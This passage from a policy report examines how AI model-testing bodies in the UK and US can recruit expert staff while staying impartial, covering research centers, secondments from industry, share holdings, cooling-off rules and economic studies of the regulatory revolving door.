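Defense centers have similarly expanded into other work. In 1975, RAND spent 46% of its professional hours on work outside defense, and MITRE spent 37%. An August 1996 GAO report on the management of defense centers found that broad mission statements could let them take on work outside their proper scope, and that officials still had trouble deciding which tasks belonged at the centers.

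Congress contributed to the drift it complained about. Because agencies do not choose centers by lowest bid, Congress set ceilings on what the Pentagon could spend on them, and it began enforcing these across the board in 1967. A Pentagon advisory panel found in 1976 that the ceilings had not kept up with inflation, which forced centers to dismiss staff or seek work elsewhere. The ceilings mostly limited staff indirectly. In 1995, only one defense center, the Software Engineering Institute, had a direct cap on staff, set at 250 technical employees.

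Letting centers take on other clients has some merit because experts lose skills they don't use. If the NRC had run out of new questions for its experts, it would soon have lost their expertise. A sensible limit would allow work for other public bodies but not for the firms under review, regardless of the center's finances.

### Is the expertise worth the price?

Congress has also complained about pay. In 1957 and 1958 IDA supplied much of the staff for the Pentagon's new research agency, ARPA, and these staff earned more than civil servants doing the same jobs. In 1961 the House Appropriations Committee called many of the contracts with nonprofits "merely a subterfuge to avoid the restrictions of civil service salary scales".

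The committee was right in a sense, since one of the aims was to avoid those restrictions. In 1962 a committee appointed by President Kennedy replied that the government should raise its own salaries so that it could attract first-class scientists itself. It still saw a place for the nonprofits, which it thought could be independent of both government and the market "if strongly led". The 1976 panel judged the centers' salaries reasonable and their work good, but its members were the Pentagon's own advisers.

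GAO calculated that in fiscal year 1995 a defense center cost the Pentagon about $181,000 per member of its technical staff, including salary and overheads. Prices have roughly doubled since. At twice that rate, the US center's whole budget would pay for fewer than 30 people, and specialists in advanced AI would probably cost more than the average defense engineer. An FFRDC can legally pay such people competitively, but Congress still has to provide the money.

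### Who sits on the board

The people who run a nonprofit can have commercial interests even if the nonprofit has none. The Pentagon may not fund a center if one of its trustees also sits on the board of a profit-making Pentagon contractor, unless the Pentagon has approved the center's conflict-of-interest policy. In 1996 GAO called the Pentagon's controls on objectivity "sparse and inadequate", partly because they relied on such policies, as the 2026 rules still do.

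Those rules cover trustees with ties to contractors, but not officials who retire from the sponsoring agency to manage a center it funds. Such managers know what the agency needs and can get its attention, which makes the center more useful. They may also find it hard to tell former colleagues that a favored program has failed. Serving officials can influence a center more directly. In the mid-1990s, generals made up most of the boards that set the direction of RAND's Air Force and Army centers. A retired official is less worrying than a trustee with shares in a tested company for a body testing private companies' products, but may be more worrying for one that has to resist political pressure.

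### How quickly could an agency set one up?

NRC staff were making the case for a waste center in 1985, two years before the contract. A paper from the time, *Road to NRC's Center for Nuclear Waste Regulatory Analyses*, calls the process "a long and arduous one". To set up a center today, an agency must verify that no existing source can meet its needs, publish a notice at least 90 days ahead, notify the White House science office and get its own head's approval. Before the Pentagon, NASA or the Homeland Security Department can spend defense money on a new center, they must also report to Congress and wait 60 days. That requirement does not name the Commerce Department, which houses the US center.

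Aerospace shows that an agency in a hurry can move much faster, but the Air Force had a complete staff of engineers ready to change employers. An AI evaluation body would have to recruit its experts from companies that want to keep them.

The US center could also use an existing FFRDC. Its parent agency, NIST, sponsors one for cybersecurity, which MITRE runs. Work placed there has to fit the FFRDC's purpose or special competence. That would be easy to argue for tests of a model's hacking ability, and much harder for tests of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Because the FFRDC would answer to the same department as the US center, it could add expertise and distance from the AI companies, but no distance from the politicians in charge.

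## Can experts on loan from industry be impartial?

An agency that cannot wait years for a research center or match industry salaries can try borrowing experts from industry. Some people who would never join the civil service permanently will come for a year or two, and they bring current knowledge. Their impartiality depends largely on who pays them while they test and where they expect to work next.

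An expert on loan from an AI company is still paid by the company and expects to return, so the company controls the expert's income and next promotion. A university or nonprofit has the same control over a researcher it lends, but it usually has no model being tested. A recruit who resigns from a company to take a term appointment is paid by the government, so the company can influence them only through the chance of being rehired and any shares they still own.

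### American rules on borrowed staff

The main US law on borrowing staff is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. It lets federal agencies take people from state, local and tribal governments, universities, federally funded research and development centers and some nonprofits for up to two years, with a possible extension of two more. It doesn't cover companies, so the US center could use it to borrow a computer scientist from a university or an analyst from MITRE, but not an engineer from OpenAI. The agency and the lender negotiate how to split the salary, and the agency may pay all, some or none of it.

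The main criminal conflict-of-interest laws apply to these borrowed staff. The most important one for testers bars officials from working on a matter that affects their own finances, those of their employer, or those of an organisation they have arranged to join, unless the agency grants a waiver. The law is less effective against indirect ties. A professor whose laboratory is funded by a grant from an AI company may have no personal stake in a test of that company's model, so the agency has to find and assess the connection itself.

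The Pentagon has a separate exchange programme that does accept company employees, who stay on the company's payroll. Congress barred them from seeing trade secrets or other non-public information of commercial value to their employer. This rule makes sense for a logistics expert from a shipping firm, but an AI evaluator could hardly work under it, because unreleased models and unpublished tests are the kind of information a rival developer would pay for.

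Agencies can also appoint "special government employees", whom they expect to work no more than 130 days in any 365. Congress created the category in 1962 for occasional advisers. They can keep an outside job and its salary, and some ethics laws apply to them more narrowly, although they still can't work on matters that affect their own finances. Elon Musk had this status while leading cost-cutting that affected NHTSA. A testing body could sensibly use such advisers to criticise a test design, but it would be unwise to let them judge their own employer's results.

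The newest scheme is the US Tech Force, which the government's personnel office launched in December 2025 to bring about 1,000 technologists into federal agencies for two years. Most are early in their careers. The private partners, including Apple, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI, may nominate their own employees and have agreed to consider former members for jobs. The government pays the members, so they don't depend on a company's salary during the term, but they know from the first day which companies are likely to employ them next.

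Company employees who join on a leave of absence are a harder case. Anyone with a right to return has an arrangement for future employment. The conflict-of-interest law should therefore keep them from testing their own company's models, but it does much less to stop them from testing a competitor's.

Federal ethics rules also cover former employers. For a year after joining, officials should normally stay out of specific cases involving a former employer if a reasonable person would doubt their impartiality. The period is two years if the employer gave them an unusual payment of more than $10,000 when they left.

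### Staff lent to the UK technology department

British departments borrow staff from companies as well as nonprofits. *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* (Shone, March 2026) examined loans to DSIT, then the parent department of the UK institute. The lenders were the Tony Blair Institute (the former prime minister's think tank), the Ellison Institute of Technology, and Faculty, a British AI company. Larry Ellison, co-founder of the software company Oracle, founded the Ellison Institute and is a major donor to the Tony Blair Institute.

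The most striking case was Laura Gilbert, who had created the government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence and left Downing Street in January 2025. Gilbert soon returned on a four-month secondment. Gilbert told openDemocracy (2026), which published the investigation, that the purpose was to hand over a technical team that was moving into DSIT, and the Tony Blair Institute gave the same explanation. The article opens by naming the Tony Blair Institute as the lender, but Gilbert named the Ellison Institute. *Dr Laura Gilbert*, a biography on the website of the technology group OpenUK, supports Gilbert's account and describes one day a week on loan to each of DSIT and the Tony Blair Institute.

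Handing over a team is a good reason to bring a former official back on secondment, but doing so exposes a gap in the rules on leaving government. Those rules limit how former officials may approach their old colleagues for a new employer. A returning secondee works with those colleagues again, so doesn't need to approach them from outside.

In November 2024 the Tony Blair Institute also paid for Tom Westgarth, a senior policy adviser, to work in DSIT, where he stayed for 11 months. The investigation's opening credits him with a key role in drafting the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, but the words it quotes from his LinkedIn page are about "delivering" the plan, not drafting it. The institute pointed out that he had announced the secondment at the time.

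Faculty sent a mid-level employee to DSIT for four months from October 2024. Earlier that year, it had lent somebody to Peter Kyle for one day a week over two months. Kyle became DSIT's secretary of state after the election. Labour declared the loan as a donation worth £36,000, or roughly £600 an hour. Faculty has since won its two largest public contracts, worth £6 million and £4.5 million, from two other departments.

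Nobody has shown that these secondments led to the contracts or changed a policy. All the secondees' known work was on policy, not on testing models. The government declined to say what the Faculty employee did. It told openDemocracy that it made "no apologies" for bringing in outside expertise and that the usual propriety and ethics rules applied to all secondees.

It is unclear how much those rules require. The Cabinet Office's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants*, which govern the jobs officials take after leaving, list permanent staff, fixed-term staff and civil servants on loan to other organisations, but not people on loan to the civil service. The Civil Service Commission's *BARs Policy Review* (2026), a consultation on the same rules, says more loosely that they cover "those on secondment". Even if the rules cover incoming secondees, they are used to judge whether a new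 job is acceptable, and a secondee who returns to their employer isn't taking a new job.

A nonprofit that lends experts may itself depend on a company. The UK government has placed AI experts in departments with Meta's help, in a scheme that the Alan Turing Institute, a research charity, welcomed. The experts may be excellent and their work harmless, but a testing body considering a similar offer would have to find out who funds the lender, because knowing who employs the experts might not be enough.

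### Ian Hogarth's terms

Ian Hogarth, the UK institute's chair, was a technology investor with stakes in companies the institute would study, and he kept his job as general partner of the investment firm Plural. DSIT published the terms of his appointment, which took effect on 14 June 2023, in *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*.

DSIT found that four of Hogarth's holdings fell directly within the scope of the work: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. He sold the first three. He kept the Stability AI shares but arranged to receive no personal gain from them. He also sold a stake in Faculty, although DSIT did not consider it in scope. About a year later, DSIT accepted a secondee from Faculty.

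Hogarth sold his shares at their value in June 2023, when he became chair, whatever they were worth when the sales went through. This term removed any reward for announcing a favourable finding, or waiting while the whole industry rose, before selling. It also made the job costly. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and The New York Times reported in May 2026 that it could soon be worth $900 billion. Hogarth's stake would not have grown 225-fold, because new investors would have diluted it, but he did call the decision "expensive".

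Hogarth also agreed to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies he had an interest in, and not to share non-public information from the institute with outside interests. At Plural, he recused himself from decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies within the institute's scope, and from any direct economic interest in them, except for passive minority holdings in collective funds.

These terms combine three remedies for different problems. Selling shares removes an interest, while recusal leaves it in place and keeps the person out of particular decisions, so recusal works only if other people can make those decisions. Confidentiality is the weakest remedy because it is hard to police. A partner in an investment firm who knows from unpublished tests which companies are ahead cannot forget it when the firm discusses the market. The terms rely on Hogarth's good faith not to use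 such knowledge, although they keep him out of the most obvious decisions.

### A researcher with unvested shares

Hogarth owned his shares outright, but AI companies pay much of their researchers' compensation in shares that vest, or become the employee's property, over several years. An employee who resigns normally loses any unvested shares, and employees of a private company can usually sell vested shares only when the company allows it.

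Suppose a researcher has 10,000 vested shares and 10,000 unvested ones that will vest evenly over the next two years, each worth $100. A researcher who resigns to join an evaluation body on Hogarth's terms forfeits the unvested shares, worth a million dollars. The researcher must also sell the vested shares, which are worth another million at the price on the joining date. If the company doesn't permit a sale for a year and the price doubles by then, the researcher must give away the extra million.

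On a one-year secondment, the same researcher would receive 5,000 more shares while testing models. At the starting price, those shares would be worth $500,000, more than double the UK institute's top salary for non-leaders. They would be worth more if the company's next model impressed investors. The researcher could not comply with Hogarth's first term by selling the shares, because they would not own them yet. Pausing the vesting until the researcher returned would not help much, because the shares' value would still depend on how the company did during the tests.

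The company could instead cancel the unvested shares and pay the researcher cash for them at the joining-date price. This would end the researcher's interest in the share price, but it would be a large gift from a firm the researcher may soon be testing. In the United States, it would probably count as an unusual payment and trigger the two-year bar. If the public body paid instead, the payment to this one researcher would take a tenth of the US center's annual budget. Under US tax law, federal employees who must sell assets to avoid a conflict can defer the capital gains tax, but special government employees cannot.

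Recusing researchers from tests of companies they own shares in would not fully remove the conflict of interest. A researcher with Anthropic shares who tested only other companies' models would still have an interest in the results, because a bad result for OpenAI or Google may help Anthropic. There are only a handful of leading developers, so a tester who had to avoid one company and its main competitors would have little left to do. DSIT handled this well in Hogarth's case by asking which holdings related to the institute's work as a whole, instead of considering each test separately.

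A 2026 dispute showed that recusal can be a poor way to handle conflicts of interest in a senior job. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research with public money. When Anthropic hired him to run its international affairs, he at first planned to remain chair and recuse himself from decisions about the company. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the AI minister, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called this a clear conflict of interest and asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious for recusal.

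Clifford then decided to step down but stay on as interim chair for six more months, according to *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI*, an openDemocracy opinion piece by the campaigner Tom Darling. Darling's main objection was that Clifford would still see confidential information about British companies that Anthropic might want to buy. Recusing himself from decisions about Anthropic would not have prevented this, because the information was about other companies.

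### Tours of duty and where they lead

Most of the UK institute's industry recruits changed employers instead of coming on loan. Jade Leung led governance work at OpenAI before leaving in 2023 to become the institute's chief technology officer. Civil Service World's *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* reported that Leung would also advise the prime minister, splitting the week between the two jobs. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, joined as research director alongside an Oxford professor (UKTN, *AI Safety Institute recruits Google DeepMind researcher*, 2024).

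Irving argued in *Why I joined AISI* that most people at AI laboratories mean well but that market forces constantly push them to put speed ahead of caution. He asked many people for advice before moving, and all but one thought the institute was the better choice. He was also relieved to leave work that improved safety but might speed up the technology.

Two years later, in *Reflections on AISI*, Irving (2026) announced that he was leaving for family reasons and would start a nonprofit in California for research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He will still advise the institute. He also writes that when he left DeepMind, he believed most of the safety research worth doing needed a company's models and computing power. He now calls that "a bad take" and thinks company safety teams settle on a narrow range of approaches, partly through groupthink.

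Kwak calls this kind of shared assumption cultural capture, and Irving's seems to have faded after he spent some time elsewhere. A short loan might not be long enough for that to happen. But Irving is one person, and a poor guide to the average leaver, because he had decided against returning to a company and was using the essay to recruit a successor.

The institute's other leavers are hard to trace. DSIT published names and new employers only for fairly senior officials, and the job titles on its 2025 list do not identify anyone as institute staff. The list does show how the department treated AI officials who went to AI companies. James Lowe, the department's head of AI engineering, left on 1 December 2025 and became a member of technical staff at Anthropic the next day. Daisy McGregor, a deputy director for international AI policy, joined Anthropic's external affairs team 18 days after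 leaving.

McGregor could not contact the government for three months or lobby it specifically for Anthropic's benefit for a year, but the department exempted work on Anthropic's agreement with the government. Lowe got no waiting period or lobbying ban, only the standard duties to protect privileged information, avoid commercial discussions before leaving and check the rules before taking another job. In the same year, a deputy director who became head of communications at the charity One Small Thing received a two-year lobbying ban.

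The difference makes sense if the danger is lobbying, since engineers rarely lobby. But the danger for a testing body is that an evaluator who joins a developer takes along knowledge of unpublished tests and of how competitors' models performed on them. A lobbying ban does not prevent this, and it is not easy to separate privileged information from the general skill of designing tests, which leavers may use freely.

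### Cooling-off rules without penalties

The British rules aim to stop officials from favouring a future employer, exploiting their old contacts, or giving one company secrets about another. They apply to senior civil servants for two years after they leave, and usually to everyone else for one year. Officials below the most senior grades have to apply for approval only if one of seven conditions holds. Two of these would apply to almost any evaluator who moves to an AI company: official dealings with the new employer in the previous two years, and access to its competitors' commercially sensitive information.

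The department can then refuse, impose a wait of up to two years, or set other conditions. Only permanent secretaries, the top officials in each department, face a standard minimum wait, which is three months. The Cabinet Office's guidance also expects officials not to work in a sector for which they held regulatory or commercial responsibility. The UK institute regulates nobody, so most of its staff could argue that this expectation does not apply to them.

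The guidance treats a return to a former profession as a mitigating factor, because the applicant gained the relevant experience before joining the government. This is fair to a lawyer who goes back to a law firm. It is more awkward for tours of duty, because it also relaxes the rules for an evaluator who goes back to the laboratory they came from and may have expected to do so all along.

The Business Appointment Rules also have little force. The Ethics and Integrity Commission, an official standards body, reported in July 2026 that they had no meaningful sanctions, and that legal experts thought them unenforceable without criminal penalties. Its proposals included penalties for employers and a public register of serious breaches (Allott, 2026, *Cabinet Office 'should explore sanctions' for breaches of Business Appointment Rules*). The report also warned that legal enforcement could deter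 talented people from joining the public sector. When the government abolished the previous watchdog in 2025, Pat McFadden, the minister responsible, similarly said the old system "puts people off government roles" (Civil Service World, *Revolving-doors shakeup*).

The Civil Service Commission took over much of that watchdog's work. In September 2026 it published its first audit of how departments apply the rules to less senior staff, and on 17 November it published a review recommending ways to modernise the rules. Its consultation had asked whether contracts could help enforce the rules.

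Rules on entry can help keep experts impartial. After the collapse of Greensill Capital, a finance company whose founder had worked as a government adviser, the lawyer Nigel Boardman's review, *A report by Nigel Boardman into the Development and Use of Supply Chain Finance* (2021), proposed limits on new officials' dealings with their former employers. Such limits don't reduce recruits' later earnings, so they are less likely to put people off than restrictions on later jobs. However, the testing body needs enough staff to assign someone else when work involves a recruit's former employer.

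The warning that waiting periods deter recruits is plausible for AI evaluators, who can earn far more elsewhere and may not accept two years out of a fast-moving field. But most of the deterrent is the lost income, which the public body could cover. The rules already allow a department to compensate people during a waiting period if it cannot find them other work and has consulted the Cabinet Office. Six months' pay at the UK institute's top salary for non-leaders would cost £72,500. If 20 evaluators a year left for companies they had tested, the total would be about £1.5 million, or roughly 2% of the institute's budget. After six months, much of what an evaluator knew about unreleased models would be out of date, though a good unpublished test might still be in use.

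## Do regulators go easy on future employers?

Cooling-off rules are based on the assumption that officials soften toward companies that might hire them. Economists have tested this using records from several agencies, and the results vary by job. US patent examiners approved more applications from the firms that later employed them. But lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, tended to have tougher records if they later joined firms that defend clients against it.

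### Two predictions

The pessimistic prediction is that officials are lenient and firms reward them with jobs. Barney Frank, a former congressman, said of credit analysts that criticising a company and then hoping it will hire you "goes against what we know about human nature", in an interview quoted in *The Job Rating Game* (2019), on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. This can happen without a deal. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) point out in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* that a bribe needs an explicit agreement, which a whistleblower can expose. An official who wants a job only has to notice which former colleagues the industry hired.

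The optimistic prediction is known as the human capital hypothesis. If firms hire former officials for their knowledge of the rules, an official who plans to leave has a reason to learn the subject well and enforce the rules strictly where employers can see it. Officials might also favour needlessly complicated rules, because knowing them makes officials more valuable to employers. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, call this "regulatory schooling". It also distorts regulation, but it does not make officials lenient.

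Both predictions can be true of the same person. A lawyer might prosecute everyone hard to build a reputation and still spare the one firm they hope to join, so comparing officials who leave with officials who stay cannot rule out favouritism. A good test needs a record of who made each decision and who later hired them. Researchers can then check whether an official treated the future employer better than other firms, and whether other officials treated that firm more harshly. Cases also have to reach officials roughly at random, because otherwise an official could favour a firm by picking its easy cases. Later evidence of whether the decisions were right also helps.

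### Patent examiners

The US Patent and Trademark Office comes close to meeting these conditions. It sends each application to a unit that handles one narrow technology, and the unit assigns it to an examiner roughly at random. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, matched more than a million applications from 2001 to 2015 to the examiners who decided them. They used the public register of patent practitioners to identify which examiners had left, and for which firms. Nearly all who left joined law firms that file applications for inventors.

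These examiners approved 12.6% to 17.6% more applications from the firm that later hired them than from other firms, or roughly 8 to 12 extra patents for every 100 applications. The lower estimate comes from the strictest comparison, which adjusts for how generous each examiner was and how successful each firm was overall.

An innocent explanation is still possible. An examiner might come to admire a firm that happened to send good applications, and then apply to work there. Several further results make this less likely:

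- Examiners were also more generous, by about five percentage points, to other firms in the same ZIP code as their eventual employer. These were firms they might have joined but didn't.
- The extra leniency toward future employers averaged 7.4 percentage points in years of weak job growth and 16 points in years of strong growth, when a job offer was a more realistic hope.
- Examiners who later left were kinder to firms near the colleges they had attended, which they had chosen before they ever saw an application. Examiners who stayed at the office showed no such pattern.

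The leniency also seems to have lowered the quality of the patents. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, but the other patents those examiners granted received 6% to 9% more citations than their colleagues' patents. Tabakovic and Wollmann interpret the second result cautiously, but one would expect it if firms hired good examiners who had nevertheless done them favours.

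The examiners had plenty of discretion to go easy on firms that might hire them. A supervisor must review every decision, but supervisors have their own cases and a reason to keep output high, so the review is mostly a formality. The cover sheet on each decision names both the examiner and the law firm, so each knows who the other is. An examiner with two years' experience earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while one with a law degree can start at a law firm on as much as $160,000. Tabakovic and Wollmann doubt that a conspiracy is needed to explain the results, since people tend to avoid annoying someone they are about to ask for a favour.

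### Credit analysts

Analysts at credit rating agencies often leave to work for firms they have rated. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared these analysts' ratings with those of other agencies. It found that analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before switching jobs, but found no inflation in their ratings of other firms. The effect was modest, about a tenth of a standard deviation according to Tabakovic and Wollmann.

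Elisabeth Kempf found that analysts at the rating agency Moody's who left for firms they rated were more accurate overall than their colleagues. According to ProMarket, they rated their future employers about as accurately as other analysts did until their last year at Moody's, when their accuracy on those firms began to slip. Rating agencies are private companies that have to keep investors' trust, so the temptation to go easy on a future employer could be stronger in a government office that has no competitors.

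### Securities lawyers and bank supervisors

Most of the evidence that regulators are strict comes from finance. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) traced the careers of 336 SEC trial lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of them left for private law firms. The study looked at how much money the SEC collected, whether the lawyer referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether the charges named the chief executive. It didn't rely on the number of wins because 93% of the cases settled, so wins would have revealed little about effort.

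In cases with damages, SEC lawyers who later left for law firms won larger amounts than their colleagues. Their other results were similar. The differences were greater for lawyers who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. Moving from the median to the 75th percentile in how often the new firm did this work was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings, and a 7.4% higher likelihood that the SEC charged the chief executive. Able lawyers may have both won more and received better job offers, but even then the SEC got tough enforcement from people who were about to leave.

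Some results fit the pessimistic prediction better. Lawyers bound for these specialist firms were softer on some measures if they worked in Washington, close to the SEC's senior officials, or if their new firm already employed many SEC alumni. Contacts are probably most valuable in those cases, so officials may be stricter when employers are paying for skill than when they are paying for access.

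The study covers only cases in which the SEC had already filed charges. A lawyer who wanted to protect a company could do so more safely by never bringing the case, and the SEC does not release data on targets it investigated but did not charge. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, made this objection in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*. His group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before an investigation reached litigation. In the Toyota case, too, a study of NHTSA's final rulings would have missed the questionable decision, which concerned the scope of the inquiry.

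Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, studied the hiring of executives who had worked for US financial regulators, in a sample that *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* puts at 994 listed firms. When a firm announced such a hire, its share price rose by an average of 0.6% relative to its industry. The rise might reflect investors expecting favours from the regulator, but the new executives may also have made the firms safer. In the quarter after the hire, firm-specific share-price volatility fell by about 7.5% of its average, and leverage fell too. Shive and Forster found little sign of lighter enforcement or lower fines in the two years before and after a hire, though they could see only public enforcement. They conclude that any quid pro quo is "not flagrant".

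Lucca and colleagues collected the online CVs of about 34,000 people who had worked for American bank regulators. More of them left for the private sector when and where enforcement was harsh, whereas fewer should have left if banks rewarded leniency with jobs. The researchers call this evidence "admittedly naïve to some extent", because totals cannot show how any one official treated a future employer. Harsh enforcement might also make banks more eager to hire any former regulator, including the lenient ones.

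The same CVs show that staff have been leaving regulators sooner. Of the people who started at a regulator in 1988, about 88% stayed for three years or more, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later. Better-educated staff left sooner than others, and more people left during economic booms. An AI evaluation body is hiring during an AI boom, so it should expect to lose its best-qualified people quickly, whether or not any of them go easy on future employers.

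Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang also found that US regulators who later moved to the private sector took more enforcement actions and handled more complex rules than those who did not. They think these officials were building up their skills and reputations. But agencies may give the hardest work to their best people, whom firms then want to hire. If so, the prospect of a job need not have changed anyone's behaviour.

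### Coming from industry and hoping to return

Most of these studies look at where officials went next. *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1992) used data on Australian nursing home inspectors to separate the effect of having worked in the industry from the effect of hoping to work there. It found three distinct kinds of captured attitude. Some inspectors identified with the industry, some sympathised with homes' difficulties in meeting the standards, and some weren't tough.

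Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to have less tough attitudes. Coming from the industry did not predict the other two attitudes, but hoping for a job there did. Neither attitudes nor career histories explained much about how toughly inspectors enforced the rules, so an inspector could apparently sympathize with a home's managers and still report its violations.

In a smaller set of 195 records from the SEC study, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference in results between lawyers who had joined from private firms and those who had not. This is mildly reassuring for the UK institute, which hires many of its senior people from AI companies, but neither study involved recruits who still owned shares in a firm they were judging.

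Makkai and Braithwaite also found that tougher inspectors were more likely to leave the agency. If that happened at an AI evaluation body, its judgments could become more lenient over the years even if no evaluator changed their mind. Tracking only the staff who leave for AI companies would miss tough evaluators who move elsewhere, such as to universities.

### Rotating the examiner

Another remedy is to limit how long the same official judges the same firm. US bank supervision provides good evidence about a version of this in which two agencies take turns. Under a 1994 law, state and federal examiners alternate at many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months, and rate the bank's soundness each time. Because the turns follow a set schedule, differences between the ratings should reflect the examiners and not the bank.

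*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) found that federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners did. An earlier version of the study covered examinations from 1996 to 2010 at banks with less than $10 billion in assets, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*. The gap was widest in the score for management quality, which probably leaves the most to an examiner's discretion. State examiners then undid some of the downgrades by raising ratings more often.

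States whose examiners were most lenient compared with federal ones had higher rates of bank failure, and the gap between state and federal ratings at an individual bank helped predict whether it would later get into severe trouble. Agarwal and colleagues traced the leniency to state examiners' concern for the local economy and their agencies' shortage of money and skilled staff. They found no support for the revolving door as a cause. Lucca and colleagues cite a later version of this work as showing that state regulators who gave harsher ratings were more likely to move to the private sector.

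Alternating the examiners revealed the leniency but did not end it. Before the 1994 law, state and federal agencies both oversaw banks in every period, and supervision became significantly more lenient when they began taking turns. Researchers can still use the schedule to measure the effects of supervision. *Supervising Failing Banks* (2026), for example, uses it to study how strict supervision early in the 2008 financial crisis affected what happened to banks later.

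The Nuclear Regulatory Commission rotates individual inspectors. Since 1978 it has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, and they live in the surrounding communities. The commission planned to move each of them at least every five years to keep them objective, but GAO's *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation For Maintaining Objectivity Of Resident Inspectors* found that it had not yet made anyone move. Moving cost an inspector about $7,700 out of pocket on average, and the commission feared that many would resign.

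The limit has since become much looser. NRC (1997) reported that resident inspectors had less experience than in the past and that more of them had left in each of the previous four years. A year later the commission raised the limit to seven years, for what NRC (1998) describes as budgetary reasons. In September 2025 it raised the limit to ten years because it still had trouble filling the posts. Commissioner Hanson (2025) argued in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* that forcing people to move made the posts harder to fill. In *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025), the memo recording the decision, the commission told staff to assess later how the change affected recruitment and retention, but did not ask them to assess its effect on objectivity.

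The commission has cheaper safeguards as well. It expects managers to oversee inspectors' work at the plants, as set out in NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities*. In one of its inspection programmes, NRC (2026) requires resident inspectors to spend at least a week a year at another site, but such visits are easy to drop when staff are short. The commission's measure of whether resident inspectors get enough varied experience was red for 2025, which NRC attributed to that year's government shutdown.

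Rotation mainly keeps inspectors from growing too close to a plant's managers. A rotated inspector may still want a job in the nuclear industry, and can be just as accommodating at the next plant.

### What decides the direction

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) notes that the revolving door can be more desirable at some agencies than at others. The studies above suggest some reasons, but this is an interpretation, since none of them directly compared different kinds of official.

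Officials can only impress future employers with work those employers can see. An SEC lawyer's cases go to court, where defence firms watch the lawyer at work. A large penalty hurts the client of the firm the lawyer may later join, not the firm itself. If anything, tough prosecutors give companies a reason to hire expensive defence lawyers. A patent examiner's decisions are seen mostly by the firm whose application is at stake, and a thorough examination can hurt that firm. Credit analysts are closer to patent examiners, because a harsh rating directly hurts the firm they hope to join.

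Discretion matters because an official can only do a favour where the rules leave room for one. Patent examiners had a lot of discretion and little supervision. State and federal bank examiners also differed most on the score that depended most on judgment.

The effect of concentration among employers is harder to assess. Brezis and Cariolle found that, among the 20 biggest diversified US banks, the top five were more likely to hire the regulators with the most "bureaucratic capital", roughly the knowledge and connections people gain in public office. When a few firms offer most of the good jobs, an official who offends one of them has fewer alternatives.

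These studies cover other industries, so applying them to AI testing is an inference. Like the credit analysts, AI evaluators assess companies that might later hire them, since they test the models of a small number of developers. Developers often see results that are kept from the public, so an evaluator's possible future employers often have the clearest view of their work.

The prospect of a job with an AI developer probably encourages evaluators to be strict in some parts of their work and lenient in others. Developers have good reason to hire people who can quickly break their safeguards, since they would rather learn about flaws before release. Anyone can check a successful attack, so evaluators who look for such flaws can show their skill by being strict. But why a model failed a dangerous task is a matter of opinion, and a cautious explanation could delay a release. An evaluator who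 gives the developer the benefit of the doubt there is unlikely to be caught, and may not even notice doing it.

It would be difficult to check statistically whether AI evaluators favor future employers. The patent study had a million decisions and could compare how examiners treated a future employer with how they treated hundreds of other firms. AI evaluators usually work in teams and test models from a handful of developers, nearly all of them possible employers. If evaluators were a little too generous to every developer, comparing the developers' results wouldn't reveal it.

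Evaluators could also favour a future employer by being hard on its rivals. ProMarket describes research in which people were more optimistic about the firms that went on to hire them and more pessimistic about those firms' competitors. Recusing an evaluator only from tests of the future employer's models would not prevent this, because they could still test its rivals' models.

The bank examinations suggest a more practical check, which is to have two teams judge the same thing independently. A second team could re-score a sample of each test's records without knowing who scored them first or, ideally, which developer built the model. That team should include people who are not looking for work at an AI company, such as academics or staff from another country's institute. A consistent gap between the two sets of scores would reveal leniency in time to correct the result. It would not prove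 that anyone was lenient in order to get a job, since the state bank examiners were lenient for other reasons.

The timing of the analysts' lapses also suggests taking evaluators off a developer's tests as soon as they start discussing a job with it. That would only partly help, because the patent examiners favoured nearby firms that never hired them.

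## Who should pay, choose and admit the testers?

An evaluator who might later work for the company being tested has a reason to be lenient. If the company also chooses and pays the testing organisation, the prospect of another contract gives everyone there the same reason. Six leading AI companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors in roughly this way by the end of 2026. The best evidence on how such arrangements turn out comes from western India, where economists and a pollution regulator changed who chose and paid the auditors at about half of 473 factories.

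### Pollution audits in Gujarat

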